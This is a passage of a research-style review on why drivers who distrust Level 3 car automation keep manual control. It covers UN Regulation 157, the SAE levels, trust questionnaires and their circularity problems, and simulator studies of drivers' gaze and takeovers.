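# Why drivers who distrust Level 3 automation keep manual control and avoid other tasks

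## What Level 3 driving asks of the driver

In Level 3 driving automation, also called conditional automation, the car does all the driving within its operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the system may drive. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road while the system is driving, but must take over when the car signals. An activity the driver does in the meantime, such as reading, typing or watching a film, is a non-driving-related task (NDRT). The car's signal is a takeover request, and the driver's return to manual control is a takeover, whether the car requested it or the driver chose it.

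Some drivers never switch the system on. Others switch it on but soon take the wheel back, or leave it on and keep watching the road as though they were still driving. This behavior can have causes other than distrust, which is the most obvious one. Telling the causes apart requires understanding what the car does and what it leaves to the driver.

### One motorway trip

The details of a Level 3 trip depend on the car, but the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for one type of system, the Automated Lane Keeping System, which steers and controls speed on motorways. The system must be off by default each time the driver starts the car. It becomes available only when the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over, the self-check and data recorder are in order, and the weather and road fall within the operating conditions. The road must bar pedestrians and cyclists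 and have a physical barrier between opposing streams of traffic. Even then, the driver must deliberately activate the system. Manual driving therefore requires no decision, and a driver who hasn't activated the system may distrust it or may have forgotten that the car has it.

Once active, the system holds the lane, sets the speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. It must also handle emergencies and its own failures. The 2023 text allows speeds up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in the original version. However, a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

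The car also monitors the driver. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. None of the regulation's examples of these signs requires the driver to look at the road, so a driver who is reading a novel can pass this test, though one who has fallen asleep should not.

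A driver watching a film on the car's centre screen may receive a takeover request because of an event known in advance, such as the driver's exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The request must be visible and come with a sound or a vibration, and the film must stop as soon as it is issued. Within four seconds the request must become more insistent. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless a severe failure forces it to act immediately.

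At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal upper target in the regulation, it needs another nine seconds and about 163 metres to stop. The stop must be complete before a planned event, so a car that held its speed for the ten seconds would have to issue the request more than 520 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres.

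The driver looks up and takes hold of the wheel. The system now applies a stricter test than it did during the film. Holding the wheel ends the automation only if the driver's gaze or head is turned to the road or the mirrors. Steering, or braking with a hand on the wheel, also ends it. The driver then has a fully manual car, because the regulation forbids an automatic switch to any lesser function that keeps steering or holding speed, although emergency braking stays on.

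### Why the film is both the benefit and the burden

The main benefit of Level 3 over Level 2 is free time. A Level 2 system already steers and controls speed, so a driver who must keep watching the road gains little from Level 3. People seem to want the free time. *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020), a review for the British Department for Transport, describes an experiment by Burnett, Large and Salanitri in which 49 people drove a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days. The car did the driving for about 23 minutes of each trip, while the participants could do as they liked. During the week, 80% of them used a smartphone and 25% read something on paper. Some moved the seat back to make room for a laptop, and some swapped their driving glasses for reading glasses. One slept on the Wednesday and two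 on the Friday. The simulator had no driver monitoring and posed no danger, so these figures are better evidence of what people would like to do than of what they would dare to do on a real motorway.

When the takeover request comes, the driver has to look up from a screen, perhaps empty their hands and move the seat forward, and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. Kinnear and colleagues found consistent reports that non-driving-related tasks make takeovers slower and worse. The rule that stops the film applies only to the car's own displays, so the driver still has to put down a phone or a paperback. A driver who keeps watching the road avoids this burden but gives up the free time.

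### Who watches the road and who is the fallback

The level numbers come from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The middle levels differ in who must watch the road and who is the fallback, meaning who must respond when the system cannot continue.

| | Who drives while the system is on | Who must watch the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (partial automation) | The car steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision | The driver, at all times | The driver, at any moment |
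| Level 3 (conditional automation) | The car | The car | The driver, after a takeover request |
| Level 4 (high automation) | The car | The car | The car |

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the driver's responsibility more than what the car visibly does. Under the official text on driver control assistance systems (the regulators' name for Level 2 systems), published on EUR-Lex, drivers may disengage from driving only at Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, the driver remains responsible throughout.

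Levels 3 and 4 are harder to tell apart, because a car that can stop by itself seems to need no human fallback. In SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, a Level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover, while a Level 4 system must handle the fallback itself. The magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a later update allowed some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at Level 4. Designers of Level 3 systems still count on a human to respond, and the automatic stop covers the case where nobody does. Under UN Regulation 157, the car may stop in its own lane if it cannot reach a better place. Kinnear and colleagues point out that if another vehicle then hits the stationary car, the driver who ignored the request may still count as the cause of the crash.

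SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of J3016, defines the levels by the role each party is designed to have, whatever people actually do. A driver who neglects the road while using a Level 1 system still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a driver who always watches the road in a Level 3 car is still using Level 3.

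### What the driver may and must do

J3016 classifies systems and is not law, but its table of roles is the usual starting point. As reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the table says that the driver determines when it is appropriate to engage the system and becomes the "fallback-ready user" once it is engaged. That person must respond in good time to takeover requests and be receptive to vehicle failures that affect driving. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry association, the human does not have to monitor the road or supervise the system while the feature is on, but a licensed driver must always be available.

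UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for manufacturers seeking approval for a car. National law still governs driver behaviour, including whether a Level 3 driver may hold a phone. Neither the standard nor the regulation requires a driver to turn the system on, keep it on or look away from the road. The regulation lets the driver override the system at any time, except that when a collision is imminent, the system may delay its own deactivation or suppress an input that would cause the crash.

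On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules cover Level 3 and above (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulation 157 will remain, but a proposal would exempt lane-keeping systems from it if authorities have already approved them under the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). The driver's role is still unsettled, and the FIA, the international motoring federation, has asked regulators to make the role of the "fallback user" clear and consistent across legal frameworks (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

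### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), distinguished trust from reliance. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is what the person does, which for a Level 3 driver means activating the system, leaving it on and no longer watching the road.

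Lee and See link trust to use of the automation through a chain of steps taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence, among other factors, can intervene along the way. Self-confidence here means a driver's belief in their own ability to drive manually. A driver may trust the system and still leave it off because the exit is two minutes away and turning it on is not worth the effort. Another may have little trust in it but turn it on anyway because they are exhausted after a night shift. A car in manual mode is therefore weak evidence that its driver distrusts the automation.

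Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. On a graph of trust against capability, Lee and See draw good calibration as a diagonal line, with overtrust above it and distrust below. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust is that some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. A driver can also trust one function and not another, such as trusting the car to hold its lane but not to react when someone cuts in.

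Lee and See define distrust as less trust than a system warrants, so by their definition it is always an error. In ordinary usage, distrust means low trust, whether justified or not. The ordinary sense is better for studying drivers because low trust can be correct, as when a system often brakes for no reason, and researchers seldom know in advance whether a given driver's doubts are justified.

Low trust can also have different sources. The perspective article *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) describes the three layers of trust in Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which many studies of automated cars use. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation in general, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, such as the manoeuvre, the weather and how sure drivers feel of their own skill. Learned trust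 comes from knowledge and experience. Part of it forms before the first drive, from news reports, acquaintances or the owner's manual, and the rest develops with use.

The article, some of whose authors have worked with versions of this model, objects that it draws no clear line between situational and learned trust, so researchers use the terms in different ways. Learned trust grows out of particular situations, which makes the two hard to measure separately. The article proposes a simpler division between the expectations a driver brings to the car and the calibration that comes from using it. This division suits Level 3 well because a driver who has never activated the system has only expectations to go on.

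### Three ways of staying in control

Lee and See treat reliance as engaging or disengaging automation, though they acknowledge that it is often more graded. Reliance on Level 3 automation is visibly graded, because the driver stops driving in one step and stops watching the road in another. Writers who describe distrusting drivers as "staying in control" tend to lump together three behaviours that drivers give up at different points.

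One way to keep manual control is never to activate the system. The driver then does all the driving, so no takeover occurs. To establish this behaviour, a researcher needs to know that the system was available, because a trip outside its operating conditions would have no activations whatever the driver wanted.

A driver who has delegated the driving to the system may also take control back without being asked, perhaps because the car's behaviour alarms them or only because they want to leave the motorway early. In vehicle data, this should appear as a deactivation with no takeover request before it. However, under UN Regulation 157, a driver who presses the brake or accelerator, or operates the indicator, triggers a takeover request. Anyone who counts such a request as initiated by the car will miss an unasked takeover.

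The last behaviour is leaving the system on while watching the road instead of doing an NDRT. In usage data, these drivers will look satisfied with the system. Only a camera, an eye-tracker or an observer can reveal that they are supervising the car as if it were a Level 2 system. The availability check cannot reveal this either, because a driver who is reading and one who is watching the road can both pass it. Kinnear and colleagues described a spectrum from full attention to the road to sleep, and thought drivers were unlikely to keep paying full attention after handing over control. The drivers described here are at or near the full-attention end. Drivers can also combine monitoring with an NDRT. Some of the commuters in the simulator listened to music or podcasts, which left their eyes free for the road, so a study has to record monitoring and NDRTs separately.

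These behaviours also differ in what the driver learns from them. Someone who never activates the system learns nothing about it at first hand, and according to the 2023 perspective article, NDRTs can hinder calibration because they stop drivers from observing the car. A driver who activates the system and keeps watching sees every cut-in and braking manoeuvre. Watching may therefore be a passing stage in which trust forms or a settled habit, and a single drive cannot show which. In an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, cited in the article, 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which regulates only speed and distance, drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Those drivers had to watch the road throughout, so the result may not carry over to Level 3, but it is a reason to be wary of studies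 that call a driver distrustful after one session.

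## How to measure trust and willingness to hand over

Counting distrusting drivers, or finding out why they keep manual control, requires a numerical measure of trust. In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) used a nine-item questionnaire to sort drivers into a trusting and a distrusting group before a simulator experiment. The items cover both trust and delegation, which means handing the driving to the system. This combination makes the scale convenient for studying drivers who keep manual control, but it also causes the scale's main problem.

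### The nine items and how to score them

Drivers answer each item on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Manchon and colleagues took items 1 and 4 from a 2012 paper by O'Cass and Carlson, items 5 and 7 from a 2011 paper by Egea and González, and the other five from work by William Payre and colleagues. The table below shortens the items' wording. An item's loading measures how closely its answers follow the common factor, which is whatever the nine items share. The last column shows how much of the variance (the spread of drivers' answers) this factor accounts for.

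| Item | What the driver rates | Loading | Variance explained by the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feeling safe in an automated vehicle | .80 | 65% |
| 2 | The system being safer than manual driving | .86 | 74% |
| 3 (reversed) | Preferring to keep manual control on every occasion | .55 | 31% |
| 4 | Trusting the system's decisions | .77 | 60% |
| 5 | Trusting the system to manage complex situations | .74 | 55% |
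| 6 | Delegating in bad weather, such as fog or rain | .82 | 68% |
| 7 | Focusing confidently on other activities instead of monitoring | .88 | 78% |
| 8 | Delegating when driving is boring | .69 | 48% |
| 9 | Delegating when tired | .54 | 29% |

A high answer counts as high trust on every item except item 3, where it means the driver strongly prefers to "keep manual control". Subtracting the item 3 answer from 7 reverses it, so that 6 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 6. The trust score is the average of the nine numbers after this reversal and lies between 1 and 6.

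Claire, an invented driver, thinks well of the system but loves driving. She answers the nine items 5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 2, 5, 2 and 3. Item 3 is reverse-scored, so her 6 becomes 1. Her scores then add up to 31, for a mean of 3.44, just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Without the reversal, her mean would be 4.0, above the midpoint.

The scale has no fixed cut-off, so whether Claire's score of 3.44 makes her a distrusting driver depends on who else answered. Manchon and colleagues gave it to 90 volunteers, divided them into two groups with a clustering algorithm, and kept the 20 most extreme people from each. In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) gave the same items to 61 drivers and split them at the median. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, Chen, Huang and Zhang (2023) sorted 204 Chinese drivers into three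 groups with a ten-item version. A median split puts about half of any sample in the distrusting group, even if every driver in the sample is enthusiastic. Group sizes like these therefore don't show how common distrust is.

The scale also needs care at Level 3, because Manchon and colleagues had their drivers read a description of a Level 4 system just before answering. A Level 3 driver has to stay fit to take over, and fog or heavy rain may be outside the system's operating conditions. Drivers who understand these limits have good reason to give low answers to items 6 and 9, so being well informed would lower their trust scores.

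High willingness to hand over control can also be a warning sign. For *Conduite complètement automatisée*, a French doctoral thesis on fully automated driving, Payre (2015) surveyed 421 drivers online. Payre told them that they would remain responsible for the car, but 70.6% still scored above the midpoint on questions about delegating driving when over the alcohol limit, tired or on medication. Payre treated this as a warning of misuse. Researchers studying Level 3 should therefore describe a Level 3 system to the drivers, keep the wording of the items, and report items 6 and 9 separately.

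### How well the scale performs

Manchon and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .93. Alpha usually runs from 0 to 1 and rises as people answer the items more consistently, so .93 is high. They also used exploratory factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that could explain why answers to the items correlate. A single factor accounted for 56.41% of the variance, the average of the last column in the table.

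The confirmatory factor analysis gave much weaker support than the earlier results for treating the scale as a measure of one thing. The analyst fixes the model beforehand, here one factor behind all nine items, and checks how well it reproduces the correlations in fresh data. The comparative fit index (CFI) was .80 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was .22. Payre's thesis gives the usual benchmarks as a CFI of at least .95 and an RMSEA below .08. Even the lower end of the confidence interval for the RMSEA, .11, misses the benchmark. Manchon and colleagues made the generous judgement that the model seemed appropriate given the small number of observations.

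The test used only the 40% of the data set aside for it, and the reported fit statistics (a chi-square of 48.2 on 27 degrees of freedom and an RMSEA of .22) imply a sample of about 16 drivers. A one-factor model of nine items has 18 quantities to estimate, which is more than the number of drivers. A test this small can't show whether the scale measures one thing or several.

Sixteen is 40% of 40, which suggests that the analysis used only the 40 drivers in the experiment, not all 90 volunteers. Those 40 were chosen for having the highest and lowest total scores on the scale, so they will tend to score high or low on each item too, which raises the correlations between items. The alpha of .93 and the loadings are therefore probably higher than they would be in an ordinary sample of drivers. Anyone adopting the scale should re-estimate both on their own data, ideally from a few hundred drivers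 not selected for their trust.

### Why preferring to drive is not the same as distrust

The loadings are inflated, but the differences between items are still informative. Readiness to focus on other activities has the highest loading, .88, so the common factor accounts for 78% of its variance. Preferring manual control loads at .55 and delegating when tired at .54, so the factor accounts for only about 30% of the variance in each. Most of the variation between drivers on these two items therefore comes from something other than the trust that the scale's items have in common.

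Some of the remaining 70% must be noise, since people answer single questions inconsistently. For item 3, some of it may come from the reversed wording. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, negatively worded trust items often form their own cluster because of how people respond to such wording. But item 9 is worded positively and loads just as low, so reversal is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

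The delegation item about handing over in fog loads at .82, much higher than the items about handing over when bored (.69) or tired (.54). This makes sense, since trust should matter a great deal when fog puts the system's ability in doubt. Boredom and tiredness are facts about the driver, who may want to hand over or keep driving for reasons that have little to do with the car. Someone who enjoys driving may score high on item 3 whatever they think of the system. The loadings don't identify these other reasons, but they support the view that wanting to drive is partly something other than distrust.

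### The circularity problem

Four of the nine items (3, 6, 8 and 9) are about delegation, and item 7 is about giving up monitoring. If a researcher calculates the trust score from all nine and then reports that distrusting drivers prefer manual control, the finding is partly true by construction, because the score already includes the preference for manual control.

The effect can be large. If the nine items had equal variance and were completely unrelated to each other, the total score would still correlate with the sum of any *k* items at √(*k*/9). That is .33 for item 3 alone and .67 for the four delegation items together. Many researchers would call .67 a strong relationship, although trust has no connection to delegation in this example. The real items are related, so some of the correlation would be genuine, but you can't tell how much from the total score.

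The overlap can be traced to Payre's scale of acceptability, meaning how willing people are to accept and use the technology. Items 2, 3, 8 and 9 match questions from that scale. Payre measured trust separately, with six other items. Moving the acceptability questions into a trust scale made them stand for trust instead. *Trust in automated vehicles* warns against using "trust" as an umbrella term in this way and recommends separate measures for trust, the intention to rely on the system, and reliance itself. The same problem appears in a survey of owners of Level 2 cars, *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust*, whose section on trust includes being hesitant to activate the system, doing other activities while it is on, and being unwilling to hand over control.

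The problem is milder when the outcome is the driver's behavior. In the simulator experiment of Manchon and colleagues, the distrusting group spent more time watching the road, and this result is not built into the trust score, because the score does not include eye movements. In item 7, however, drivers predict whether they could do other things instead of monitoring. A link between the score and gaze may therefore show only that people behave roughly as they expected to. That helps to predict who will watch the road, but it is weaker evidence that trust is the reason.

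### How to separate trust from delegation

The simplest remedy is to score the items in separate groups instead of averaging all nine. Items 1, 4 and 5 are about the system alone and can serve as a short trust score. Items 3, 6, 8 and 9 make up a delegation score. Item 7 should be reported separately as a measure of readiness to stop monitoring. Item 2 should also be reported separately because it compares the car with the driver, and drivers who rate their own skill highly can disagree with it even if they trust the system.

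On this scoring, Claire has a trust score of 4.67 and a delegation score of 2.0. Another invented driver, Marc, works nights and answers 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5. His 2 on item 3 becomes 5, so his total is 31 and his overall score is 3.44, the same as Claire's. But his trust score is 2.33 and his delegation score is 4.5. The nine-item average does not show that Claire trusts the car but wants to drive, while Marc doubts the car but would hand over anyway.

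This division is a proposal based on the content of the items, and it needs testing. With enough drivers, an analyst can compare how well a one-factor model and a model with separate trust and delegation factors fit the same data. The delegation score may itself need splitting. In Payre's survey of 421 drivers, a two-factor model fit the acceptability questions well (CFI .97, RMSEA .07), and the factors correlated at only .38. The first factor included the questions about manual control, safety and boredom, and the second included those about tiredness, alcohol and medication. In a later simulator study that included a system breakdown, drivers' average score on the second factor, interest in delegating while impaired, fell from 5.2 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, while the first factor did not change significantly.

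Once trust and willingness to hand over have separate scores, the analyst can regress willingness to hand over on trust, self-confidence and enjoyment of driving, each measured by its own questions. The coefficient for trust estimates how much willingness changes with trust among drivers with the same self-confidence and enjoyment of driving. Asking about willingness and trust on different days reduces the risk that answering habits, such as agreeing with everything, produce the correlation between them. Whether the driver activates the system is a separate variable, which should come from the car's records.

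Payre's simulator study measured trust separately from whether drivers took back control. During the drive, another car pulled out unexpectedly in front of them, and six of the 69 drivers took back control. Afterward, all 69 rated their trust on six items (alpha .82). Their ratings did not correlate significantly with whether they had taken over (r = −.15), but with only six takeovers, the test had little power and could have missed a real link. One of the six items was also about drivers' confidence in their own ability to take over, not their trust in the system.

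### Other questionnaires

Several established questionnaires avoid the circularity. In the best known, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate 12 statements about a system, such as being wary of it or finding it dependable. None of the statements is about whether they would use the system, so the scale is a sensible choice for testing whether trust explains delegation. Researchers have used it for many kinds of automation, which also allows comparisons between studies.

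Jian's scale has positive and negative statements, and researchers disagree about whether distrust is a separate dimension or the low end of trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* leans towards treating it as the low end of trust, since a separate distrust factor may be another product of negative wording. Analysts using the scale should report scores for the positive and negative statements as well as the total, so that readers who take either view can use the results.

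*Under pressure*, a simulator study of a ransomware attack and a screen failure in an automated car, used two scales that help identify what a driver's doubts are about, which is not possible from a general score. The 19-item Trust in Automation Scale has six dimensions, including the system's reliability, how understandable it is, and the intentions of its developers. The six-item Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving measures trust in a particular situation, such as one overtaking manoeuvre.

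Any questionnaire should ask about a specific system. According to *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, earlier studies often used general statements about trusting autonomous vehicles. A person responding to such a statement could be thinking of either a robotaxi or a Level 3 car on a motorway.

### Single questions during a drive

Trust changes within minutes, and drivers can't fill in a 12-item questionnaire while the car is swerving. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 drivers in a Level 3 simulator to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system at that moment. They asked over the intercom eight times in each 15-minute drive, timing the question for 10 and 90 seconds after particular events. They also counted takeovers and used eye-tracking glasses to record how long the drivers looked at a video. One drive was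 sunny. In another, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking, and part of the participants' payment seemed to be at stake.

| | Sunny drive | Risky drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

In a third drive the car swerved into the next lane. Trust fell immediately and then recovered over several ratings, which a single questionnaire at the end would have missed. Trust and reliance moved in the same direction, and because the researchers kept the three measures separate, the scoring did not guarantee this. However, these are averages across drives and do not show that the drivers with the least trust monitored the most. Ebinger and colleagues note that earlier studies of that link have mixed results.

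Single questions about trust are imprecise and don't show why a driver gave a particular answer. *Trust in automated vehicles* advises using them only when there is no alternative. Their results can also differ from those of a full scale. Manchon and colleagues used item 4 of their nine-item scale, on trusting the system's decisions, as their single question. Over the simulated drive, the trusting group's average rose by 0.60 points on that item but by only 0.08 on the full scale, so the other eight items must have risen by only about 0.015 points on average.

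Manchon and colleagues suggest that the single question is less sensitive than the full scale, because only the full scale showed distrusting drivers gaining more trust than trusting ones. It is also possible that trust in the system's decisions grew while the trusting group's other answers, including those on delegation, stayed the same. The published averages can't settle this, but anyone with the scores for each item could check.

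### Indirect measures

Recording eye movements, hand position and takeovers does not interrupt the driver, and people can't adjust these behaviours as easily as a questionnaire answer to please the researcher. A 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between drivers' ratings on a single trust question and how often they checked the road. But glances are only indirect evidence of trust. Drivers may also look up because they are curious, because reading makes them feel sick, or because someone has told them to.

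That last possibility complicates a comparison of Levels 2 and 3. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 25 drivers in a simulator that behaved the same way for everyone. Only the instructions differed. The Level 2 group had to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brakes and their attention on the road, while the Level 3 group only had to be ready to take over if the system requested it. Each driver went through eight near-collisions. The researchers rated hand position at five moments around each collision alert, from 1 (both hands at rest off the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of it).

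The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, a statistically significant difference. On Jian's scale the two groups were nearly equal, at 3.56 and 3.70, and a second questionnaire showed no significant difference either. Petkac and colleagues took the Level 2 group's higher hand position as a sign of lower trust, and concluded that questionnaires may overlook something that behaviour reveals. A simpler explanation is that the Level 2 drivers held the wheel because their instructions required it, and Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that compliance may account for part of the difference.

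The comparison within the Level 3 group is more useful because those drivers all had the same instructions. The only significant correlation was the opposite of what was expected, as drivers who reported more distrust held their hands lower (r = −.65). This could easily be chance, since the group had about a dozen people and several correlations were tested, and it does not support hand position as a measure of trust.

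Indirect measures may not agree with each other either. In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026), 30 young men completed a 12-item trust questionnaire and then drove a simulator at Levels 0, 2 and 4. Their questionnaire scores did not reliably correlate with differences in their gaze, hazard detection or reaction time between Levels 2 and 4. Those three differences were also almost unrelated to one another, with no correlation above .14. With 30 participants, a correlation below about .36 is not significant at the usual threshold, so the study could have missed a moderate link with trust. Even so, it gives little reason to treat gaze and reaction time as interchangeable measures of trust.

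Using gaze to measure trust is also circular. If a researcher defines distrusting drivers as those who keep checking the road, then it is true by definition that distrusting drivers watch the road. Gaze is better treated as a measure of reliance.

### Which measure to use when

| Measure | Use it to | Do not use it to |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-item scale, averaged | Sort drivers into groups before an experiment, when the outcome is behaviour | Explain delegation by trust |
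| Items 1, 4 and 5, with delegation scored separately | Find drivers who trust the system but prefer to drive | Compare scores with studies that average all nine items |
| Jian's scale | Test whether trust explains delegation, or compare with other studies | Follow changes from minute to minute |
| 19-item Trust in Automation Scale | Find out what a driver's doubts are about | Take quick readings during a drive |
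| Situational Trust Scale | Rate trust after a particular manoeuvre | Describe general trust in the system |
| One spoken question | Follow trust through a drive | Find out the reasons for low trust |
| Gaze, hand position, takeovers and activation | Measure reliance | Stand in for trust |

A study of Level 3 drivers who keep manual control can use Jian's trust scale before the first drive and again at the end. Before the first drive, the researcher can also ask separate questions about delegation, self-confidence and enjoyment of driving. During the drive, the researcher can ask one spoken question about trust after each chosen event, while the car and a camera record activations, takeovers and gaze. Some drivers should do the same drive without the spoken questions, because asking people eight times whether they trust the car may itself prompt them to look up and check.

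## How to observe what trusting and distrusting drivers do

A driver who doubts a Level 3 car can leave the system off, take back the wheel before the car prompts them to, or leave the system on and watch the road. An experiment can record these acts only if its rules allow them. The most important rules are whether participants may decline to use the automation or turn it off, and whether they choose their own non-driving-related task (NDRT) or the researcher assigns one.

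### What the rules let drivers show

Manchon and colleagues disabled manual control in their simulator so that all 40 participants would meet the same traffic events under automation. Anyone who had taken over just before the roadworks would have been watching the road because they were driving, so the researchers could not have compared their gaze with that of the other participants. But with manual control disabled, participants who would have taken over could only watch the road, and the data don't distinguish them from those who were content to supervise.

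By contrast, in the week of simulated commuting described earlier, Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019, *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*) let drivers delay handing over control, take it back part way, or never use the automation. Drivers asked for each change by speaking to the car. They brought their own things to do, and the researchers only reminded them that they might have to resume control. All three behaviours can occur under these rules, but each participant's drive is slightly different, which makes participants harder to compare.

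Assigning the NDRT causes a different problem, because gaze then mostly measures how demanding the task is and how obedient the participant is. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020) had 13 drivers ride on a closed test track in a car that steered itself at 60 km/h, with instructions to keep the system on until a takeover request. The drivers did this once with no task, once while reading tongue twisters aloud from a phone, and once while typing them. On average they looked up at the road 2.2 times while reading and 1.5 times while typing, but the drop in glances did not reflect greater trust. Eleven of the 13 said they trusted the system with no task, six when reading and only three when typing. They likely looked up less while typing because it needs both eyes and hands, whatever the driver thinks of the car.

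Assigned tasks can still show what drivers are able to do. In *Drivers' Ability to Engage in a Non-Driving Related Task*, Klingegård, Andersson and colleagues (2020) put ten people behind the wheel on a public motorway in Gothenburg while a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. For three minutes, the participants matched rotated shapes on a tablet, with seven seconds for each set. They did as well as they had in an office, and some were surprised at how easily they could disconnect from driving. But all ten worked for Volvo Cars or the research institute RISE, and the researchers had told them that Volvo was responsible for safety. The study doesn't show whether a driver who distrusted the automation would have picked up the tablet unprompted.

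### Trusting and distrusting drivers who cannot take over

Manchon and colleagues, who let participants choose their own activity, provide the clearest comparison of trusting and distrusting drivers. After ten minutes of practice, the 20 most trusting and 20 most distrusting of their 90 volunteers spent 30 minutes on a simulated motorway at 130 km/h. They could use their phones, read, listen to the radio, or play games on a tablet in the centre console. Twice the car sounded a warning five seconds before handling an obstacle by itself. At roadworks it braked at about 6 m/s² and changed lanes. Behind a slow truck it braked at about 7 m/s² and came within 1.5 seconds of a collision before it could pass. UN Regulation 157 classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so participants had some reason to look up.

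The researchers coded each driver's gaze from video every tenth of a second. Distrusting drivers spent 43.4% of the time looking at the road, the mirrors and the car's displays, compared with 28.3% for trusting drivers. Distrusting drivers spent 50% of the time on non-driving-related tasks, compared with 62.8% for trusting drivers.

The distrusting drivers still spent half the drive on other tasks, and only one person in each group did nothing but watch. Distrust changed how people divided their time, at least when they could not leave the automation.

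Drivers spent 21.9% of the time purely monitoring, with no NDRT under way, but about 36% of their looking time went to the road and the car. The difference must come from glances during an NDRT, or from activities such as listening to the radio that leave the eyes free. A study that records only the activity will therefore miss a good deal of monitoring. The two groups differed significantly in how long they looked at the road but not in how often, so a study that only counted glances would have missed the effect of trust.

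The result on road watching is some evidence, but it is weak. The test statistic for the difference between groups was 4.64, just above the 4.11 needed for significance. The comparison also used only people at the two ends of the trust scale and left out the 50 volunteers in the middle, which makes the effect of trust look larger than it would in an ordinary sample. The difference in gaze at non-driving-related tasks (50% against 62.8%) was not statistically significant.

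Manchon and colleagues also report a highly significant chi-square test on drivers' activities, in which distrusting drivers monitored more and read less. This result deserves little weight. If each of the 38 drivers was counted once, the chi-square statistic could not exceed 38, and the reported 27.3 would mean that the two groups had almost nothing in common. Their averages are fairly close, so the researchers must have counted something other than drivers, such as shares of time, in which case the significance level doesn't mean much.

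#### Did the distrusting drivers gain more trust?

On the nine-item scale, the distrusting group's trust rose by an average of 0.77 points over the half hour, and the trusting group's by 0.08. Chance can explain part of this difference, though experience with the automation may also have raised trust mainly among the distrusting drivers. Any questionnaire score is partly chance, so people picked for very low scores include some who happened to answer more negatively than usual. When they answer again, their average rises, and the average of people picked for high scores falls, even if nobody has changed their mind.

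The published numbers fit this explanation. If the drive raised everyone's trust by 0.425 points, and drift towards the average raised the distrusting group's score by 0.345 points and lowered the trusting group's by the same amount, the distrusting group would gain 0.77 and the trusting group 0.08, exactly as published. On the single trust question, the groups started 1.8 points apart, or about 0.9 either side of the middle. For each group to drift back by 0.345, two sets of answers from the same unchanged people would have to correlate at only about .6. That is low for a good questionnaire, so drift probably accounts for only part of the difference.

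The wording of the questions also changed. Before the drive, people judged how safe they would feel in an unspecified automated vehicle, and afterwards how safe they had felt in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt. Researchers can correct for the drift simply by selecting people on one set of answers, asking them again when they arrive, and using the second set as the starting point.

After half an hour of largely successful automation, the distrusting group scored 3.85 out of 6 on the single question, still well below the trusting group's starting score of 4.70.

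#### Gender and the level of automation

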